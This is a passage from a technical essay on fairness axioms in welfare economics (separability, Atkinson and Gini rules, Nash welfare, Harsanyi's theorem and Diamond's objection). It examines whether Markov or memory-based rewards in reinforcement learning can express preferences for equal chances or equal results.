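Subgroup decomposability is an axiom for indices, and the related axiom for a welfare function W is separability. It requires that the ranking of changes that affect only some people not depend on the levels of everyone else. In symbols, if W(a, b) ≥ W(a′, b) for one b, the same must hold for every b, where a and a′ are possible levels for the affected people and b is the levels of everyone else.

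This has a surprisingly strong consequence. If there are at least three people, each person's amount matters, and the ranking is continuous (so that tiny changes in amounts never produce jumps), then separability implies that some set of functions gᵢ reproduces the ranking as a sum:

x is at least as good as y exactly when Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢ(yᵢ).

With anonymity, the same function g applies to everyone. Fleming (1952), in *A Cardinal Concept of Welfare*, built a measure of social welfare on ethical postulates of this kind, and Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, gave the general theorem. W. M. Gorman later showed that if separability holds for two overlapping groups, it also holds for their union, their overlap and the people in exactly one of them, so it doesn't have to be checked for every group.

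We can see why by building g. Ann, Ben and Cal each start with 1 unit, and we measure other raises against a raise for Cal from 1 to 2. We mark the level at which Ann's raise from 1 is worth exactly as much as Cal's raise. We then mark the next level, where a further raise for Ann is worth the same amount again, and continue upwards. Because of separability, Ben's level doesn't affect where Ann's marks fall. We then mark Ben's levels in the same way.

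A step up for Ann or for Ben is worth the same raise for Cal, so a step up for Ann cancels a step down for Ben, whatever their levels. With Cal's level fixed, only the total number of steps matters, and g(u) is the number of steps it takes to reach u. A smaller raise for Cal makes the steps smaller, and continuity determines g at the levels between steps. When the welfare function is the product and the first step goes from 1 to 2, every step doubles the level, so the levels are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and g is the logarithm to base 2.

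Debreu derived the result from a theorem about three families of parallel lines in a plane. If the axes are Ann's and Ben's amounts, the families are the lines where Ann's amount is constant, the lines where Ben's is constant, and the designer's indifference curves. Relabelling both axes in steps straightens the indifference curves into parallel diagonals.

The construction needs a third person to act as the rod. With only two people, separability requires only that a gain for one is good when the other's level is fixed, and many rules that are not sums satisfy that. The construction also needs continuity. Leximin is separable but not continuous. It prefers (1, 100, 100) to (1, 1, 1), but (1, 1, 1) to (0.999, 100, 100), a jump that no sum of individual terms can reproduce.

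The remaining axioms determine the shape of g. The transfer principle makes it strictly concave, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability in Measuring Income Inequality*, derives Atkinson's formula by adding scale invariance. The rate at which the designer trades one person's amount against another's, g′(x)/g′(y), must then stay the same when both amounts are multiplied by t. Differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

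x g″(x)/g′(x) = y g″(y)/g′(y).

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal a constant. The solutions are powers of x and the logarithm, which are Atkinson's functions. If we require translation invariance instead, the same steps make g″/g′ constant. Then g is an exponential, which gives Kolm's index.

Whether Heitzig and Potham's penalty on power, the sum of 2^(−W), is "leftist" or "rightist" depends on the units. The penalty is exponential in bits, so giving everyone one more bit never changes how it ranks distributions, which makes it "leftist". But for someone with N options, 2^(−W) is 1/N, so measured in options the same penalty is Atkinson's rule with ε = 2, which is "rightist".

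A decomposable index is not necessarily separable. Fine shows that the decomposable, scale-invariant indices allow more functions than Atkinson's approach does, because they compare the sum of f(xᵢ) with f at the mean. Such an index treats people separately while the total is fixed, but an action that changes the total also changes the mean, and therefore everyone's term.

Designers can lose separability more simply by scoring a list as its mean minus a multiple of some measure of spread. If the multiple is 1 and the measure is the variance, (1, 4, 7) scores −2. Giving the best-off person one more unit, without taking anything from the others, lowers the score to −3.9.

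### What the generalised Gini rule does instead

Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1, from worst-off to best-off, and an agent can give two people either (3, 4.3) or (2, 6) without affecting a third person.

If the third person has 0, (3, 4.3) scores 3×0 + 2×3 + 1×4.3 = 10.3 and (2, 6) scores 3×0 + 2×2 + 1×6 = 10, so the agent should choose (3, 4.3). If the third person has 10, (3, 4.3) scores 3×3 + 2×4.3 + 1×10 = 27.6 and (2, 6) scores 3×2 + 2×6 + 1×10 = 28, so the agent should choose (2, 6).

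Moving from (3, 4.3) to (2, 6) takes 1 unit from the poorer person and gives the richer one 1.7. When the third person is at the bottom, the two have weights 2 and 1, so offsetting the loss requires a gain of 2, and 1.7 is too little. When the third person is at the top, their weights are 3 and 2, so a gain of 1.5 offsets the loss, and 1.7 is more than enough. By the theorem, no choice of g can turn this rule into a sum of individual terms.

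People disagree about whether this counts against the rule. It seems strange that a decision about two people should depend on how well off a third person is, when the decision doesn't affect that person. The rule is also harder to apply, because the agent has to know everyone's level before it can make a local choice. But people do care about relative position. Someone with 4.3 units is the richest of the three in one case and in the middle in the other, and a designer may think this affects how much a further gain matters.

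Ng (2000), in *From separability to unweighted sum*, finds the case for separability compelling and argues that adding one individualist axiom leads to the plain sum of utilities. A plain sum gives no weight to how evenly wellbeing itself is distributed, but g can still be concave over litres of water if it describes how much good each extra litre does.

The Gini rules satisfy a weaker form of separability, which applies only as long as nobody changes rank. According to *An elementary characterization of the Gini index* (2015), the ordinary Gini index is the only function that satisfies this weaker separability, anonymity, scale invariance and a convention that fixes its scale.

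### The axiom that singles out Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, applied the axiomatic method to policies. Each person has their own reward function, so a policy produces an expected return for each person. Mandal and Gan's rules therefore measure how equal those expected returns are, not how equal the actual results are.

They propose four axioms. Pareto optimality requires that a policy score strictly higher than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Anonymity is as before. Continuity requires that if one policy ranks between two others, some mixture of the other two's occupancy measures scores the same as that policy. The last axiom, "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", requires the comparison of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each person's expected returns under the two policies.

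If every state offers at least four actions, only one measure satisfies all four axioms, up to a change of scale that preserves the order. It is Nash welfare, the product of the expected returns. (The product is 0 whenever anyone gets nothing, so strict Pareto optimality needs everyone's return to be positive.)

Most of the result follows from the ratio axiom, as an example with two people shows. By anonymity, (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie. Going from (1, 2) to (2, 1) doubles one person's return and halves the other's, so the ratio axiom makes every such change neutral, whatever the starting point. Tripling one return and dividing the other by 3 is neutral for the same reason. These changes don't affect the product of the returns, and a series of them can turn any list into a list of equal returns with the same product. Pareto optimality then ranks the lists of equal returns by how much each person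 gets.

Generalised Gini welfare breaks only the ratio axiom, which requires (20, 1) and (10, 2) to tie. With a weight of 2 on the worse-off person and 1 on the better-off, their scores are 22 and 14. Under the minimum, their scores are 1 and 2, which breaks the ratio axiom in the opposite direction. The minimum also breaks Pareto optimality, because it ignores gains to anyone who isn't worst off.

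I don't think this proves that Nash welfare is the fair choice, because the ratio axiom is much more open to dispute than the other three.

The axiom allows a separate change of units for each person, which is an advantage if the designer can't compare one person's returns with another's. But it also rules out considering who is worse off. Halving one person's return from 1,000 to 500 exactly offsets doubling another's from 1 to 2. The changes would also offset each other if the first person's return doubled to 2,000 and the second's halved to 0.5. Anyone who thinks the poorer person has the stronger claim in both cases will reject the axiom and the argument for the product that depends on it.

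Mandal and Gan also show that, with n people, the policy that maximises Nash welfare gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximises the minimum, and that no better guarantee is possible. With ten people, someone could end up with little more than a tenth of what they would get under the second policy.

### Adding over people, days and lotteries

A measure that adds up over people need not add up over time. If the two-day assistant's daily reward is √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts that A and B receive that day, each day's help earns 1 whoever gets it. Every policy then earns 2, so the assistant can't learn to prefer one, which was also the problem with using the smaller amount as a daily reward. When a and b are the two-day totals instead, the same formula gives 2 for alternating and 1.41 for helping A twice.

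The same difficulty arises in planning. Suppose A receives 2 units on the first day, and on the second day the agent can either give 2 to B or give 1 to each. The two-day totals are then (2, 2) or (3, 1), with a welfare of 2.83 or 2.73, so giving both units to B is better. If the agent counts only the second day, the options are (0, 2) and (1, 1), with a welfare of 1.41 and 2, so splitting the units looks better.

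Standard algorithms rely on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the point where it begins. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer describe a similar failure for discounted returns under a generalised Gini rule with weights of 5/9 and 4/9. Those weights also reverse the choice in the two-day example, so a lack of separability between people is not the cause.

The axioms about people determine how a measure ranks definite lists, but not how it ranks lotteries over them. The product and the sum of logarithms rank all positive lists identically, yet they can rank lotteries differently. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain (2, 2) and an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3). The product is 4 for the certain option and averages 5 for the gamble, so an agent that maximises the expected product gambles. The sum of logarithms is 1.39 for the certain option and averages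 1.10 for the gamble, so an agent that maximises the expected sum takes the certain option. Both agents use Nash welfare, so the designer still has to choose between them.

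## Testing whether any reward can represent the preference

Once a designer has chosen a measure and decided how to rank lotteries with it, they have a ranking of policies. Two short tests help show whether any reward can reproduce that ranking and, if not, what kind of objective could.

The example is the two-day assistant, which helps either A or B each day. The state consists only of the day, so the reward on the second day can't depend on who got help on the first. AB means helping A and then B, and AA, BB and BA work the same way.

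### The same-occupancy test

If a designer prefers one of two policies that have the same occupancy measure, no Markov reward over the same states and actions can represent that preference, because J(π) = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) is equal for both policies whatever r is.

Here are three policies that all have the same occupancy measure. On each day, each person gets help with probability ½.

| Policy | Equal results | Equal chances |
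| --- | --- | --- |
| One toss, winner gets both days | 0 | 1 |
| One toss for who goes first, then alternate | 1 | 1 |
| Fresh coin each day | 0.5 | 1 |

Each person's expected total depends only on the visit counts, so a designer who cares about equal chances is indifferent among the three. One who cares about equal results prefers some of them to others, and so needs a reward that depends on what has already happened.

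We can reach the same conclusion without any coins. Let r₁(A) be the reward for helping A on the first day, r₂(B) the reward for helping B on the second, and so on. Then

J(AB) + J(BA) = r₁(A) + r₂(B) + r₁(B) + r₂(A) = J(AA) + J(BB).

If both alternations beat both monopolies, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. A reward can still rank one of the alternations first. A reward of 1 for helping A on the first day and 1 for helping B on the second gives AB a return of 2, AA and BB a return of 1, and BA a return of 0. The agent therefore learns to alternate, but the reward ranks BA, the mirror image of AB, last.

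We can also plot each policy by the probability that A gets help on day 1 and on day 2. The four fixed plans are then the corners of a square, with AB and BA at the ends of one diagonal and AA and BB at the ends of the other. The three policies in the table are all at the centre. A linear function's value at the centre is the average of its values at the two ends of either diagonal.

Abel and colleagues used this structure to prove that Markov rewards cannot express every task. Their environment has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two policies optimal. No Markov reward can express this task, whether the designer specifies it as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of runs. Changing the transitions or the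 discount factor does not help.

Their other counterexample fails the same-occupancy test for a different reason. Two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, and the designer prefers one of them. Memory does not help here, because the two policies produce exactly the same runs. A designer would face this problem if they wanted the assistant to be disposed to share during a shortage that never comes.

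### The coin-toss test

If the designer thinks two policies are equally good but prefers a lottery between them to either one, no expected reward can represent that ranking, even if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far.

To prove this, let u(h) be the total reward for run h, calculated in any way the designer likes. The value V of a policy is the average of u over its runs. If the agent tosses a fair coin once to choose between policies X and Y, half of its runs come from each, so the value of this lottery is ½V(X) + ½V(Y). When V(X) and V(Y) are equal, the lottery has the same value as either policy. The proof also works for a biased coin, and for a designer who thinks the lottery is worse than both policies.

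Equal chances fails this test because AA and BB each score 0, but a single coin toss between them scores 1. Under equal results, the toss scores 0, as AA and BB do. The agent must toss the coin only once and keep to the result, because tossing it again each day could also produce AB or BA.

A designer can get around the proof by recording in the run that a toss took place and rewarding the toss itself. But this changes what counts as an outcome, and a toss that benefits nobody would also earn reward.

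The test is based on the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between X and Y stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option Z. Suppose X and Y are equally good. Mixing X with Y gives a lottery between them, and mixing Y with Y just gives Y, so the lottery must be as good as Y. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends the axiom by imagining that a coin flip decides each lottery's outcome and that the coin has already landed, unseen. If it landed heads, you get Z whichever lottery you choose, so your choice matters only if it landed tails, when you get X or Y. You should therefore choose between the lotteries as you would between X and Y.

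A ranking can pass the quick version of the test and still violate the axiom. Suppose a designer scores policies for the water truck by the share of the expected water that goes to West. Policy X delivers 2,000 litres, with 1,000 (50 per cent) going to West. Policy Y delivers 10,000 litres, with 4,000 (40 per cent) going to West. Policy Z delivers 10,000 litres, all to East.

Two policies with the same share always mix to that share, so the preference passes the quick test. But an even lottery between X and Z sends 500 of 6,000 litres to West, about 8 per cent, whereas one between Y and Z sends 2,000 of 10,000, or 20 per cent. Adding Z to each has reversed the designer's preference between X and Y. The quick test can therefore rule out a reward, but we need the whole axiom to show that one exists.

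### Four possible results

From here on, passing the coin-toss test means satisfying the full independence axiom. The two tests together determine what kind of objective can represent a ranking, provided the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and treats policies with the same distribution over runs as equally good.

| | Passes the coin-toss test | Fails the coin-toss test |
| --- | --- | --- |
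| Passes the same-occupancy test | Markov reward (example: total help) | Nonlinear occupancy objective (example: equal chances) |
| Fails the same-occupancy test | Reward with added memory (example: equal results) | Nonlinear function of the distribution over runs (example: equal results plus equal chances) |

In the bottom-right example, a designer cares about both kinds of evenness and adds the two scores. AA and BB then each score 0 and the single toss between them scores 1, so the ranking fails the coin-toss test. Tossing for who goes first has the same occupancy measure as the single toss but scores 2, so the ranking also fails the same-occupancy test.

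Adding memory to the state can move a ranking from the bottom row to the top. If the state records everything that has happened, each complete run ends in its own unique state, and the visit counts of these final states equal the probabilities of the runs. But memory can't move a ranking from the right column to the left, because the proof of the coin-toss test already covers rewards that depend on the whole run.

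### Proof that a Markov reward exists in the top-left case

If an agent tosses a coin once to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, as in the truck example. So the set D of all occupancy measures contains every mixture of its members. If a ranking passes the same-occupancy test, we can treat it as a ranking of the points in D.

Herstein and Milnor's 1953 mixture-space theorem applies to any set whose elements can be mixed in this way. If a ranking of such a set is complete, transitive, independent and continuous, then a linear function u represents it. "Linear" means that the value of a mixture is the same mixture of its components' values.

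When there are finitely many states and actions, we can build u directly. D then has finitely many corners, each belonging to a deterministic stationary policy. Let b be the best corner and w the worst. By independence, no mixture is better than the best policy in it or worse than the worst, so every point in D ranks somewhere between w and b. If b and w are equally good, so is every other point in D, and a reward of 0 represents the preference.

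Otherwise, continuity implies that for every point d there is a probability p such that d is exactly as good as a lottery giving b with probability p and w with probability 1 − p. Independence implies that a greater chance of b is always better, so there is only one such p. Let u(d) be that p.

Now we mix d and d′ with probabilities q and 1 − q. By independence, we can replace each with its equivalent lottery between b and w. The resulting lottery gives b with probability q u(d) + (1 − q) u(d′), so u is linear.

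The last step is to turn u into a reward. A linear function on D has the form Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) + c, where c is a constant. The entries of each d add up to the same total, which is 10 for the truck, so we can add c/10 to every r(s,a) and drop the constant. The result is a Markov reward whose expected return equals u.

### Strict priority for the worst-off

The proof requires continuity, meaning that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Strict priorities violate continuity.

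Suppose outcomes are ranked by what East gets, and West matters only to break ties. X gives East 1 unit and West 10, Y gives them 1 and 5, and Z gives them 0 and 100. X is better than Y, and Y is better than Z. A lottery between X and Z with any chance of Z gives East less than 1 unit in expectation, so it is worse than Y. If there is no chance of Z, the lottery is just X, which is better than Y. The lottery is therefore never exactly as good as Y.

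*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Its motivation is safety, but a designer could treat leaving someone with nothing the same way. No finite penalty can represent this preference. If the penalty is a million, the agent will accept any risk below one in a million in return for one more unit of expected help.

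Their solution builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If we drop continuity and keep the other three conditions, we can still represent the ranking by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers that we compare in order, moving to the next only when the earlier ones tie. For the infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough, with the first tracking the probability of avoiding it and the second the expected value of everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues show that optimal policies for these "lexicographic" rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have with a scalar reward.

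Whether lexicographic rewards can give priority to the worst-off person depends on when the designer identifies that person. They can if the person is always the same, as when East always comes first. They also can if the designer judges each run separately and compares policies by the expected smaller total, using the expected larger total to break ties, although the state must then record the totals. They cannot if the designer applies leximin to expected totals, because the single toss between AA and BB is then better than either one, which violates the independence that Hausner's theorem still requires.

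In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a scalar reward can still have the right optimum. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so a large enough weight on East's returns ranks them all correctly. The reward misranks some policies that choose actions at random and give East very slightly less, because a large enough gain for West can then outweigh East's loss.

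### The five axioms of Bowling and colleagues

The first four axioms of Bowling and colleagues are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, applied to lotteries over histories rather than to occupancy measures. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility u(h) represents it, where h is a complete history.

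These four axioms are already enough for a reward with memory. When step t follows history h, we set the reward to the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history. If the utility is the smaller total, the two-day assistant gets a reward of 0 on the first day, then 1 on the second day if it helps the person who missed out and 0 if it doesn't. This proves the bottom-left case in the table. But in general the reward may depend on the complete history, which an agent may be unable to store.

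The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Let t·X mean step t followed by X. For every t there must be a number γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all X and Y, the designer is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t·X with probability 1/(1+γ), and Y with probability γ/(1+γ);
- t·Y with probability 1/(1+γ), and X with probability γ/(1+γ).

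Written in utilities, this becomes

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ [u(X) − u(Y)].

Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't create a difference or reverse one.

Equal results violates this axiom for every γ. Let t be "help A", X "help B" and Y "help A". As complete histories, X and Y both leave someone with nothing, so the right side is 0. On the left, t·X gives each person one unit and t·Y gives both units to A, so the difference is 1. The designer can't fix this by preferring to help B in one-day histories. They would then have to prefer helping B twice (BB) to helping B and then A (BA), or at best be indifferent, but they want A to get help after B has.

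This argument also covers rewards with a variable discount, because γ may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a closely related axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the ranking of two futures not depend on the past. A designer who wants people to take turns rejects this axiom, because whose turn is next depends on who has already had one.

To apply the axioms to policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its distribution of histories is always at least as good as the other's. Abel and Ho point out that the comparison can keep reversing for a long time before it settles. If it never settles, the two policies are unranked.

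An agent that needs memory doesn't always have to store the complete history. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) includes a proof that, for goals a separate monitor can track, an optimal policy needs only the current state and the monitor's state. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues add a running total of past rewards to the state. The agent then needs no other record of the past for many objectives that depend on the whole distribution of totals, such as an average over the worst cases. But they also show that, even with the running total, ordinary planning with expected rewards can't optimise all the objectives that their method can, as we would expect from the right column of the table.

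### When everyone's odds stay the same

Many evenness measures are sums of one term per person. Such sums have a blind spot once chance is involved. Consider two lotteries:

- Both people get 4 units or both get 1, with equal probability.
- One person gets 4 units and the other gets 1, and a fair coin decides which.

Each person has an even chance of 4 and of 1 in both lotteries. If the reward is g(a) + h(b), where a and b are the amounts, its expected value in either case is

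½g(4) + ½g(1) + ½h(4) + ½h(1).

So the two lotteries have the same expected reward for every choice of g and h, however steeply the returns diminish. With square roots, for example, the first lottery gives a reward of 4 or 2, which averages 3, and the second always gives 3. But the two people always end up with equal amounts in the first lottery and never in the second. The smaller amount averages 2.5 in the first and 1 in the second, so a reward based on the smaller amount can differ between them.

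The same arithmetic applies to two days in one person's life instead of two people. In one case, both days are good or both are bad, with equal probability. In the other, one day is good and one is bad, in random order. Each day has a 50% chance of being good in either case, so a reward that adds a term for each day can't express a preference against bad days falling together.

If two people receive their amounts in the same step, the designer can account for how evenly they are split by setting the reward equal to the smaller amount, which is still a Markov reward. But amounts received on different days belong to different steps, and the designer can't stop the return from adding them up.

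### Only weighted sums of several rewards reduce to one

Suppose each person i has a reward Rᵢ with expected return Jᵢ, and the designer's ranking of policies depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, as it does under equal chances. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward R represents the ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ with fixed weights also represents it. John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about social choice in 1955.

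The proof uses visit counts. If two policies give every person the same expected return, the designer must consider them equally good, so they also have the same return under R. Any change in the visit counts that leaves every Jᵢ unchanged therefore also leaves J unchanged.

So far we know this only for changes that lead from one actual policy to another. But from some policies, we can move a short distance in every direction that the environment allows. Because the functions are linear, what holds for a short step also holds for a longer step in the same direction. By a standard result in linear algebra, a linear function that doesn't change whenever k others don't change is a weighted sum of those k, plus a constant. Therefore J = w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ + c, where the constant c doesn't affect the ranking.

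In the two-day example, a designer who considers AA and BB equally good must weight help to A and help to B equally. Every policy then ties, as in the truck problem.

Skalse and Abate derive the corollary that no Markov reward represents the goal of maximising the smallest expected return unless the same person has the lowest expected return under every policy. For example, if B receives 2 units from elsewhere whatever the assistant does, B can never fall behind A, and a reward of 1 for each day of helping A captures the goal exactly. The theorem rules out Nash welfare in the same way, and the generalised Gini rule whenever the choice of policy can change people's ranks.

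A second theorem by Skalse and Abate concerns transformations of the total over a run, such as its logarithm or square root. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable infinite runs in the same order, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant.

A's side of the two-day example shows why. Suppose the designer values A's total at its square root, so zero, one and two days of help are worth 0, 1 and 1.41. The designer doesn't mind which day a single day of help falls on, so a Markov reward must be the same for help on either day. The total reward for two days is then twice the reward for one, instead of 1.41 times as the designer's diminishing returns require.

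The theorem considers every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. In an environment shaped like a branching tree, where each state has only one possible past, the designer can transform the total freely, but the state already serves as the memory in such an environment. Skalse and Abate add that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would no longer induce the same behaviour in a different environment.

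### Letting a computer run the test

For a finite environment, a computer can check whether any Markov reward represents the preference. Abel and colleagues calculate the occupancy measure d_X of each policy X and treat the rewards r(s,a) as unknowns. "X is better than Y" becomes the linear inequality Σ r d_X ≥ Σ r d_Y + ε, and a linear programme finds the rewards that maximise the margin ε. If the largest possible margin is 0, no Markov reward represents the preference.

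In the two-day example, two of the inequalities are J(AB) ≥ J(AA) + ε and J(BA) ≥ J(BB) + ε. Adding them and applying the identity for the four plans gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the programme correctly reports failure.

The calculation takes time polynomial in the length of the designer's list of comparisons, but a complete list can be very long. An environment with 20 states and 2 actions has about a million deterministic policies. If the designer only wants a set of acceptable policies to be optimal, they need to compare those policies only with the ones that differ from one of them in a single state.

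Abel and colleagues ran this check on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, no reward could represent some of the sets, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real concerns about evenness don't produce random sets, so we can't infer from these frequencies how often a reward will fail to represent them. But a rule that accepts both AB and BA is the kind of set that failed more often, because the two differ on every day.

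Whether a suitable reward exists also depends on how strictly the designer defines success. Suppose every plan except BB is acceptable. No reward can make AA, AB and BA exactly equal and BB worse, because the identity for the four plans would force BB to equal them. If the acceptable plans only have to beat BB, a reward of 1 for each day of helping A is enough. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who finds a reward for one district may have to repeat the test for the next.

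*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) describes the looser version of success geometrically. A scalar reward can put every good policy above every bad one if and only if no mixture of the good policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of the bad ones. In the square, the diagonal joining the good policies, AB and BA, crosses the diagonal joining the bad ones, AA and BB, so no scalar reward separates them.

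Miura then allows several rewards, each with a minimum expected return. If all the policies on the list are deterministic and no good policy has the same occupancy measure as a bad one, enough such rewards can always separate the good policies from the bad. Two are enough for the assistant. Requiring at least one expected day of help for A and one for B accepts AB and BA and rejects AA and BB. It also accepts the single toss between AA and BB, because each person expects one day of help. The minimums therefore secure equal chances, which is not enough for a designer who wants equal results.

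### Where these objectives stand among others

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to specify goals, including all four kinds of objective in the table. They rank one kind above another if, in every environment, it can express every ordering of policies that the other can.

In their ranking, functions of the occupancy measure are exactly as expressive as functions of the distribution over runs, which would merge the two cases in the right column. This is because they consider only stationary policies, for which equal visit counts imply equal distributions over runs. Among stationary policies for the two-day assistant, only the fresh coin is at the centre of the square. If a stationary policy helps A with probability p on the first day and q on the second, its equal-results score is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is a nonlinear function of the visit counts.

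So a designer who considers only stationary policies will never see the goal of equal results fail the same-occupancy test, and might conclude that it needs a nonlinear objective when a reward with a small memory would be enough. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their ranking changes once policies can depend on the past, because a reward with a small memory can then distinguish policies that no function of the occupancy measure can.

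They also prove that any function of runs is equivalent to a nonlinear function of a single discounted total. They choose rewards that give every run a different total, so the total identifies the run. For the assistant, we could give a reward of 2 for helping A on the first day, 1 for helping A on the second and 0 for helping B. The totals for AA, AB, BA and BB are then 3, 2, 1 and 0. A function that maps 2 and 1 to 1, and 3 and 0 to 0, recovers the equal-results score. In long runs, the total needs more decimal places than a computer can store, so Subramani and colleagues warn against assuming that the equivalence has much practical value.

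Applying the nonlinear function after averaging, rather than before, makes it possible to express different goals, such as a guaranteed minimum chance. Suppose the designer asks only that A have at least an even chance of help. Certain help and an even chance are then equally good. But mixing each half and half with no help gives A chances of 50 and 25 per cent, and only the first is acceptable. That violates independence, so no function of runs can express the guarantee.

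Another of the 17 adds a term that depends on how random the agent's choice of action is. With a large enough bonus for randomness, tossing a fair coin every night becomes the truck's only optimal policy, which no ordinary reward can achieve. But the bonus applies to the choice in each state, so it encourages a new toss every night and doesn't help a designer who wants a single toss to decide for all nights.

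Subramani and colleagues point out that, when only finitely many runs are possible, a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries over runs must violate independence or continuity if no function of runs can represent it. Whether that violation counts against a ranking that favors evenness depends largely on whether tossing a coin between AA and BB really is better than simply choosing one.

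## Deciding between equal chances and equal results: the arguments and what people choose

Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether tossing a coin between two people is better than choosing one of them outright. The dispute began with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Its premises imply that the coin toss is no better.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a rule for ranking lotteries over social outcomes from the preferences of the people who live with those outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the premises as follows:

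- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so an expected utility Uᵢ represents them.
- The preferences of the social evaluator, who ranks lotteries on everyone's behalf, satisfy the same axioms.
- The evaluator follows the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the evaluator. If someone prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, the evaluator prefers X.

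An evaluator who accepts all of this must rank each lottery p by a weighted sum with positive weights:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this in small steps, using gifts of fruit. Suppose Ann and Bob can each get a gift or nothing. Let V(a, b) be the evaluator's utility when the gifts are worth a to Ann and b to Bob, with V(0, 0) = 0, and compare two lotteries:

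- On heads both get their gifts, and on tails neither does.
- On heads only Ann gets her gift, and on tails only Bob gets his.

Ann has an even chance of her gift in both lotteries, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the evaluator is too. Since the evaluator maximises expected utility,

½V(a, b) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(a, 0) + ½V(0, b),

and therefore V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). When Bob is certain to get nothing, the evaluator has to rank lotteries as Ann does, which makes V(a, 0) a fixed multiple of a. The same goes for Bob, and the result is a weighted sum.

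The proof treats the two lotteries as equally good, and sums over people likewise cannot distinguish them. A designer who wants equal results rejects this step and so has to give up the Pareto principle for lotteries. A designer who wants equal chances accepts the step but denies that the evaluator should maximise expected utility.

Skalse and Abate point out that they had to prove their theorem about weighted sums of rewards separately, because Harsanyi allows every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while the policies in a given environment can produce only some distributions over runs.

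The economist Amartya Sen questioned what the utilities in Harsanyi's sum measure. Suppose someone prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Then U(500) − U(0) is larger than U(1000) − U(500). This inequality only restates the preference for the safe option; it doesn't show that the first $500 would do the person more good than the second. A designer who estimates utilities from people's choices between gambles is therefore measuring their caution, and needs a further argument to call the sum of those utilities a sum of wellbeing. Mongin and Pivato think later axioms can supply such an argument, but that the theorem alone does not provide one.

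### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared two ways of giving one unit of utility to either A or B. The first always gives it to A, and the second gives it to A if a fair coin lands heads and to B if it lands tails. The sum of utilities is 1 in every case, so Harsanyi's evaluator is indifferent if A and B have equal weights. Diamond preferred the second because it gives B a "fair shake", which is the preference that fails the coin-toss test. He concluded that the evaluator should not maximise expected utility.

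An evaluator who wants equal results sees no reason to toss either, as in the two-day example. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico described a case in which the two kinds of evenness favour opposite plans:

| Plan | Heads (A, B) | Tails (A, B) | Smaller expected amount | Expected smaller amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed gap | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Large gap, random winner | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 | 0 |

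In a 1975 paper on whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality, Harsanyi replied that someone who decides for society should meet at least the standards of rationality that apply to individuals. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because Diamond's example tests whether independence is a standard of rationality at all. The argument about a coin that has already landed unseen has the same problem, because it assumes that only the prize matters once the coin has landed. Diamond's supporters think it also matters that B had a chance.

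Harsanyi's other reply was that everyone has already taken part in a "great lottery of life". Before anyone knew who would be A and who would be B, each had an even chance of being the favoured person, so giving the unit to A is already the result of a fair lottery. Simon Grant and co-authors objected in 2010 that a lottery over who you are differs from a lottery over what you get, and that the same axioms need not govern both. In practice, Harsanyi's reply would also excuse an assistant that always serves the person whose surname comes first in the alphabet, since nobody chose their surname.

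### Putting the chance into the outcome

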